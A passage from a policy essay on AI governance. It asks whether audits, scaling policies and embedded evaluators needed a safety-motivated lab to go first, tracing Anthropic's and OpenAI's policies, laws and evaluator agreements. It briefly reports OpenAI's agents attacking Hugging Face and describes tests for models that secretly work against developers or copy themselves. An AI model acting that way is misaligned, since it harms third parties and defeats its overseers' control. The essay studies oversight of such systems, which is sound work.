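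But the industry was divided over the Illinois bill, which passed despite opposition from a trade group, according to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. OpenAI's support doesn't show that the legislature needed it, since the company may have expected some law to pass and backed one it could accept. We can't tell from one successful bill what would have happened if every developer had opposed it.

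Pressure from voters might now get such laws passed without the companies' cooperation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans wanted compulsory independent safety standards, even if AI development slowed down. Neither result shows support for audits specifically, and many people who worry about data centres may care more about electricity bills than about who inspects a model.

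Developers' support may affect how strong a law is more than whether it passes. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, but the Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge for an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue the order directly, and the developer would have to challenge it. Both proposals would override some state laws, which gives developers a reason to support a federal bill even if they would prefer no audits.

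A law that needed a developer's support to pass stays in force if the developer later withdraws that support. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to loosen its pledge to delay dangerous development because it had made the pledge itself. If OpenAI changed its mind about the Illinois audit requirement, it would have to persuade the legislature to repeal it or Congress to override it.

### What remains under a well-enforced law

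If a law gave assessors full access, let a public body choose them, and set penalties too high for any developer to ignore, the assessors would still depend on the existence of frontier models, but they would no longer need a developer's permission for anything the law covered. They would rely on the state instead, which could cut the regulator's budget or decline to prosecute. A developer could also leave the jurisdiction, though it would lose many customers by leaving a market the size of the EU or the United States.

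Technology could make it harder for companies to cite secrecy as a reason to limit access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an August 2026 test by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing. AVERI evaluated one of Google's smaller models without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. Both approved the code in advance, then sent the encrypted weights and questions to a protected computer. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because some of Google's code remained closed to inspection and Google's own services verified that the computer was running the approved software. Google took part voluntarily, but a law could require a similar arrangement.

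A law would still leave assessors partly dependent on cooperation, because no law can list everything an assessor might need. The developer knows which internal records are misleading and which worrying result nobody has written down. A company that wants to find its own faults may volunteer this information, while another may answer only the questions it has to. The legal minimum would be the same for both, whether or not either was founded to make AI safer.

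## Whether outside norms need a safety-motivated lab to adopt them first

California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these rules built on the scaling policies companies had been publishing voluntarily since 2023. METR proposed such policies, Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, and eleven others followed, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If those companies would have adopted them without Anthropic, METR needed only some developers to cooperate. If they would not have, METR needed a safety-motivated lab to go first, and this case supports the "someone must build" argument.

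### Where the idea came from

METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. It became independent and took its present name in December 2023. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), dates the first version of the idea to early 2023 and credits advisers including the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also helped. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing the idea with METR and pitching it.

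When Anthropic announced its scaling policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework behind it, even though Anthropic published first. Its policy came out on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had followed the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". Companies have an incentive to claim good ideas as their own, so these acknowledgements are strong evidence that the idea came from outside.

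Before ARC Evals published anything, though, it was already advising Anthropic, including on how to test whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy a year later.

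These ties do not show that METR needed Anthropic in order to write the rule. METR had been consulting "several parties", and most of its proposal is general reasoning that requires no access to a developer's systems. But METR described scaling policies as a first step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves", so it seems to have expected those labs to adopt them first.

### From one company to twelve

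OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the next two policies that METR counts among the leading examples. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that both did so before the AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says they adopted their policies "within a few months" of its own; given the summit date, the gap was at most eight months.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government announced that day that the signatories would not develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The companies also promised accountable governance and public transparency. Painter describes the commitments as an agreement to publish something very like a scaling policy. Four more companies signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)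 records the last additions in February 2025.

By March 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. It counted twelve again in December, and Meta and xAI were on that list, so both had probably published by March. The other newcomers were Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six of the twenty signatories as having produced no framework despite their commitment, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. That leaves twelve signatories with a policy of the kind METR had in mind.

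### How much the later policies share with the first

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checked the twelve policies for nine elements, which correspond loosely to the five parts that ARC Evals recommended in 2023.

| What ARC Evals recommended in 2023 | Matching elements in December 2025 | Policies with the element, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | Capability thresholds | 9 |
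| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Evaluation | Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| | Set times for testing | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| | A process for updating the policy | 12 |

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 contain all nine elements. Amazon's lacks only conditions for halting development, while xAI's has six elements and Cohere's has four. Meta and Microsoft include as many elements as Anthropic, so a company's founding purpose predicts little about how complete its policy looks.

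The count measures whether an element is present, but not how strong it is. Meta says in its policy that it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. The policies also cover different dangers. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all address AI that speeds up AI research, while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

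The overlap does not show that the later companies copied Anthropic, either. METR first drew its list of common elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to fit it. The comparison uses the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic could have borrowed from its rivals by then. All twelve companies could also have worked from METR's proposal. Painter says that METR directly advises many companies on their policies, and that a report by the research institute RAND on securing model weights strongly influenced what many of them say about security. Two outside bodies thus shaped the contents of policies at companies that may have paid little attention to Anthropic.

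### Two explanations for the spread

On one account, Anthropic made scaling policies credible by adopting one. Until then, they were a nonprofit's suggestion that developers could dismiss as unworkable. After Anthropic adopted a policy and continued selling Claude, its rivals had to explain why they had none, and they had a finished document to imitate. This is the "race to the top" that Anthropic hoped for in 2023. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, agree that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, though they do not say which companies or how they know.

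The other account is that governments would have brought about adoption anyway. Leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic noted that its policy's basic safeguards overlapped substantially with them. Anthropic also named emerging proposals from the British, European and American governments as an inspiration. By the time ARC Evals published its proposal, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a California state senator had spoken publicly about responsible scaling. A month later, Donelan's department published a list of best practices for "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compares that list with Anthropic's policy.

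The pace of adoption fits the second account better. In the eight months between Anthropic's policy and the Seoul summit, two more of the eventual signatories published policies. In the ten months after the summit, the total rose to twelve. When Painter gave his talk in early 2025, companies had been publishing policies over the previous two days, and he expected more the next morning. Companies publishing so close together were probably working to a shared deadline rather than responding to a policy a rival had published sixteen months earlier.

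However, the governments' efforts depended partly on Anthropic's. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, presented the policy at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023 (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). When officials asked companies for scaling policies at Seoul, they could point to three existing ones. Without Anthropic, there might have been two or none, and companies can more easily refuse a request that no company has shown to be practical. Governments also influenced Anthropic's efforts. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, the company welcomed the government's support for the idea and said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

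Government pressure may therefore be a case of preemption, a backup that would have produced the norm if Anthropic had not acted. To show this, a critic needs evidence that other developers were ready to act before 19 September 2023. The best evidence would be dated drafts or emails from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The public evidence is weaker. In its proposal for the British summit, OpenAI called its document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" and explained why it preferred that name to "Responsible Scaling Policy". So OpenAI was planning a policy within weeks of Anthropic's publication, which is little time to start from nothing. But OpenAI clearly knew about Anthropic's idea by then, and the proposal does not establish when OpenAI began its own work.

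If the companies' policies shared unusual terms, that would suggest copying, because two companies are unlikely to invent the same unusual terms independently. Anthropic's policy had a distinctive ladder of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Other companies did not adopt it. OpenAI sorts capabilities into High and Critical, Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, and Meta starts from particular catastrophic outcomes and works back to what a model would have to contribute. Their policies share a structure with Anthropic's, but METR had proposed that structure to everyone. The differences in terminology are weak evidence against direct copying, since a company can borrow a competitor's idea and deliberately avoid its vocabulary.

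People who wrote the later policies could say what persuaded their employers, and METR's staff heard some of those discussions. Painter reports that companies' security experts mostly want to know "what is common in the commitments that other companies are making". This is evidence that companies imitate each other, but it does not show that the company they imitate has to be safety-motivated. Once OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies, a hesitant developer could also look to two large commercial rivals.

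Anthropic probably brought the first adoptions forward, perhaps by several months, and the Seoul commitments explain most of the later spread. The timing of the norm therefore probably depended on a safety-motivated lab. It is unclear from the evidence whether METR would have failed without such a lab. By late 2026 the dependence is much smaller, because the laws on frontier AI would still require Anthropic's rivals to publish frameworks if Anthropic vanished. Those laws do not settle how demanding a framework should be.

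### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. This commitment was never quite unconditional, though many people understood it that way. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to let itself lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. METR had recommended a similar exception in 2023, provided that a company using it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

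Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the earlier exception the general rule. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to replace or greatly speed up large research teams. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It would then wait until it could make that argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

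The change affected future safeguards more than existing ones. Anthropic kept the protections it already had against chemical and biological misuse. But the earlier policy would have required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights once models reached a higher level of capability, and Anthropic turned that requirement into a recommendation to the industry. It also added a public list of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders review these reports only in certain circumstances.

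Anthropic gave three reasons. First, if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Second, its thresholds had proved much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Third, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards required at higher levels would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, for one company to achieve alone.

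Karnofsky emphasises that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to understate the risks it was supposed to measure. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next major thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the matching security requirements in that time without a pause that might last years. Anyone assessing a new model knew that declaring it had crossed a threshold would trigger those requirements.

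The argument about competitors is hard to reconcile with the story of a race to the top. METR's comparison, published two months before the revision, found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's main rivals had therefore accepted the same restraint in writing. If Anthropic had expected them to honour it, it would have had much less to lose by pausing. Its stated reason for changing course implies that it did not expect this, and so that copying the text of a norm had not made rivals confident in one another's conduct.

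In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression but said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of scaling policies. He had hoped they would push companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to build on. A commenter who defended the old policy conceded that the plan had relied on such commitments becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

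Williams and Freund came to think the revision was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have carried out. That may be right as a judgement of the company, but it does not help an outside body that was counting on the promise. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust the company set up to oversee its mission. Anthropic issued three further versions by the end of May 2026. An outside norm that needs a safety-motivated lab to give it force can lose that force if the lab later changes its position, for example because of competition from developers who were never bound by the norm.

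The revision also tests Anthropic's influence. If other companies weaken their policies in turn, as Williams and Freund fear, that would suggest they had been following Anthropic's example. If they keep stricter terms, the norm can survive without its first adopter. The result will be hard to interpret because the companies face the same pressures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Google could therefore loosen its policy for the same reasons as Anthropic without imitating it.

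### What the policies changed in conduct

The clearest effect was on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Its policy required strong protection before the company deployed a model that could substantially help people to make biological or chemical weapons, so researchers prioritised new classifiers. Karnofsky explains that engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners that sold Claude on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. These people had different managers and priorities, and he believes that they would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy. Anthropic switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

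He is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limits on how much data can leave its systems at once. He thinks the company may have neglected many smaller improvements as a result. He is also uncertain whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort.

Karnofsky helped to invent scaling policies and works for the company he describes, so he has reasons to conclude that they did some good. This also makes his admissions of failure more convincing. Painter, who also has a stake in the idea, claims more broadly, without naming any companies, that those that write such policies hire more people for security and safety because their leaders see that this work could one day delay a new model.

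By February 2026, the policies had not led any developer to stop while its rivals continued. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation had "not yet arisen". Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it did not. The company reports that some rivals have introduced bioweapons classifiers similar to its own. That would be a change in conduct as well as in written policy, but a rival might have made it to comply with its own policy, to match Anthropic or to avoid being the developer whose model helped in an attack.

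## Whether outside evaluators need a safety-motivated lab to admit them first

A developer can publish a scaling policy without letting anyone check whether its staff follow it. Embedded evaluators could check. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit a team of them long-term, and OpenAI made the same promise that day. Evaluators needed a safety-motivated lab to go first if OpenAI would not have made its promise without Anthropic's example; otherwise, any willing developer would have been enough.

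### Access before the pledge

No company was clearly the first to let outsiders test models before release. METR worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with both the British and the American institute. That doesn't settle which company was first, or how long before a release the institutes could start work. But the UK institute's agreements with Microsoft and Google DeepMind show that companies not founded to make AI safer were also willing to give it early access.

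In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the American institute check new models for national security risks before release, as MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reported. A month later the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, which Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, took as the clearest sign so far that the United States had begun to license frontier models. A developer that expects the government to hold back its models has a commercial reason to show them to the government's testers early, so goodwill may not have been the three companies' only motive.

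OpenAI did not lag behind Anthropic in ordinary outside testing. It described its programme of third-party assessments in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), ten months before the pledge. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade developers on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with diverse outside testers. Anthropic led in the other five areas.

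Anthropic seems to have shown outsiders its internal evidence earlier than OpenAI did. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, the company provided the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. A METR staff member then spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR's publications list dates the results to March 2026, and those of a comparable exercise at OpenAI to October of that year.

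OpenAI's exercise came seven months after Anthropic's, which fits the view that OpenAI follows Anthropic's lead. But OpenAI also had its own reason to let outsiders in after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it had let METR and Redwood investigators into its offices before Anthropic made its pledge.

### From the pledge to the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026). The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including how the company trains them. Amodei compared the team's members to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He pledged that Anthropic would give a team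 this access whatever its rivals did, and he called on governments to require the same of other developers.

Amodei wanted evaluators inside the companies mainly because he wanted the companies to slow down together, and none could trust such an agreement without a way to check it. He wanted the slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. For the second reason, he cited METR's report. The most important promise of access that evaluators have received was therefore based partly on something they found at OpenAI, with OpenAI's permission.

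Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support but did not promise access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but outlined no specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recorded Hassabis's support.

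Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also said that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to fund them.

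Evaluators set out minimum conditions in a September letter, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, according to Reuters. Besides control over findings and broad access, the signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out, it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture may be large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it has an obvious reason not to offend it. METR is better placed in this respect, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

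On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord lists four safety measures, including a partnership between each company and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could meet the review commitment by hiring a firm to check one narrow part of its work, which is much less than Anthropic and OpenAI had promised 17 days earlier. The accord mainly added a commitment of some kind from Google, Meta and xAI.

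### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two days after the accord, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* identified them as the researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

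Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reported that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and the three said in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. In the letter, they also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported that they denied being the source of a press article about security concerns over the company's latest model.

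OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

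OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. It may have a good reason that it cannot publish without repeating the breach. Either way, its remaining staff have cause to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to a CNBC article reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An evaluator who works inside a company learns a good deal from conversation, so a signed agreement with the chief executive is less useful if the engineers avoid the subject.

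### The dispute over publication

Meanwhile, the companies were negotiating over what evaluators could publish. Both had endorsed editorial independence in September, but Reuters' sources said they were still seeking strict control as late as 5 October.

The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for lab employees to observe the embedded teams. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If that ban had applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and evaluators as a group would have lost some of the bargaining power that comes from being able to work with several developers.

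By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Reuters published its report the following week, so the report did not cause the change, though Anthropic may have known that reporters were asking. The evaluators' letter was already public. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

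Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Both companies' initial positions had fallen well short of their public promises, and Anthropic changed its position after evaluators objected publicly. So even at a safety-motivated lab, the evaluators may have won some of their freedom through their own bargaining.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction as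 long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models from METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an important question depends on them. The team is also separated from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets while allowing METR to keep working with other developers.

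Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may contest in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has started at the lowest level, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

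OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi quoted the terms at length:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
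- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models to help monitor and correct training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

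| | Anthropic's terms for METR, October 2026 | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Short pilots, such as four months for Apollo |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | An agreed topic for each assessor |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records for each project |
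| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI limits whom assessors can talk to |
| Checking the company's safety commitments | Part of the role, under the September pledge | Not part of any of the four projects |
| Publication | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories | OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
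| Objecting to redactions | METR may do so in public | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's rules bar Apollo from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. An employee's unconfirmed warning could still point Apollo towards a problem, but Apollo would need other evidence to describe the problem publicly.

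The table also makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because it shows only the best of Anthropic's three levels. SecureBio needs approval to publish, whereas OpenAI told Apollo that it would not request a redaction merely because a finding was unfavourable. A narrow project can also give an evaluator deep access. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, sample versions of the model from different stages of training, and read records of the model's behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluator doing this with a closed model.

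Zvi welcomed the projects but denied that they kept Altman's promise, because assessors who cannot see the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain staff have nothing like an employee's access. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which he found plausible, but did not mention Altman's promise. The three researchers OpenAI had fired also saw the announcement as a retreat. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

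OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and noted that nobody had yet standardised such assessments. It may offer more in 2027. But Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a grievance against the company, but if his account is accurate, Altman made the promise before OpenAI had worked out how to keep it.

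In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says Anthropic has not fully kept its own promise either. He thinks both companies discovered that even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide, which makes real employee-like access burdensome and annoying to provide.

### Explanations for the two promises

Amodei (2026) describes how one lab's example changes the others in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

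If this is how it works, rivalry and Anthropic's motives are parts of the same explanation. OpenAI matches Anthropic to avoid losing researchers, but one company has to start the competition. But Amodei offers no figures, and he is defending his company's strategy. Zvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, which would mislead the companies that hear about it. Recruitment can hardly explain Altman's reply on 12 September, because candidates had not yet had time to choose Anthropic for its embedded evaluators. Altman may have expected the effect, or he may have wanted to avoid looking less responsible than Amodei.

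Commercial motives could also explain why Anthropic went first. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. A promise of outside scrutiny might reassure investors, and a general slowdown would help whoever was ahead. If those were its reasons, any leading company might have made the same promise, and evaluators did not need a safety-motivated lab to admit them first.

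This explains the promise better than it explains the terms. OpenAI was also seeking a very high valuation and needed to repair its reputation more than Anthropic did, yet it gave evaluators less. OpenAI may have had more to lose from disclosure after a summer of serious incidents, or Anthropic may have given more out of concern for safety. The public evidence does not rule out either explanation.

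The summer's events put pressure on every developer. The Tribune reported in *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) that on the day of the pledge, Representative Ro Khanna told Amodei that his plan did not go nearly far enough, and that Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI withdraw GPT-6 Astra if it could not guarantee the model's safety. An Anthropic researcher had just publicly resigned over the race to build self-improving AI. By the time OpenAI signed its November agreements, voters had elected a new Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin estimated that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash in that election, and noted that four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

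The timing suggests that neither Anthropic's motives nor the pressure was enough alone. Anthropic had been safety-motivated since its founding, but it promised lasting employee-like access only after the attack on Hugging Face and similar, less severe incidents of its own. OpenAI had known about its agents' role in the attack since July and had invited investigators in August. Altman said the pace of development had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in the weeks before 12 September. But OpenAI promised employee-like access only after Anthropic did.

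If Anthropic had disappeared on 11 September, OpenAI would still have had its outside testing programme, its working relationship with METR and Redwood, and good reason to show that it had its agents under control. Trump would probably still have wanted an accord, and OpenAI would probably have signed it. Short projects on agreed topics, much like those of November, would have been a natural way to comply. The OpenAI agreements are therefore fairly weak evidence that evaluators need a safety-motivated lab to admit them first.

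METR's position at Anthropic is stronger evidence. No other frontier developer is known to give outsiders comparable access, so METR would have lost that access if Anthropic had disappeared. OpenAI's terms give little reason to expect that another company would have replaced it. Critics would also have had no public standard for calling OpenAI's terms inadequate if Altman had not made his promise. Still, a single case cannot show that Anthropic's safety motive produced its generous terms, since Anthropic differs from its rivals in other ways too.

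### Google, Meta and xAI

The three remaining American developers offer a rough check on these explanations. By early December 2026, none of them appeared to have announced embedded evaluators, though all three had signed the accord and Hassabis and Musk had praised Amodei's essay. Google's models had also been involved in security incidents that year. Incidents, political pressure and Anthropic's example therefore did not automatically lead a company to admit embedded evaluators.

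It is too early to conclude that they won't follow. In the eight months after Anthropic adopted a scaling policy, only two more developers did so, and most of the others waited for governments to ask. Google and Meta had also shared internal models with METR for the Frontier Risk Report months before the pledge, so they evidently don't object to outside scrutiny as such. In June Google had called for audits of frontier models under government oversight, and it may prefer to wait for a law that binds its rivals equally. There is less reason for optimism about xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's July index and received a failing grade.

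Amodei's essay of 30 November includes embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that some lawmakers wanted much more, including a ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei had called for compulsory access from the beginning, and his November essay warns against relying solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. A law requiring access would admit evaluators to Google, Meta and xAI whether or not Anthropic's example influenced those companies.

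## What each kind of dependence implies for the argument

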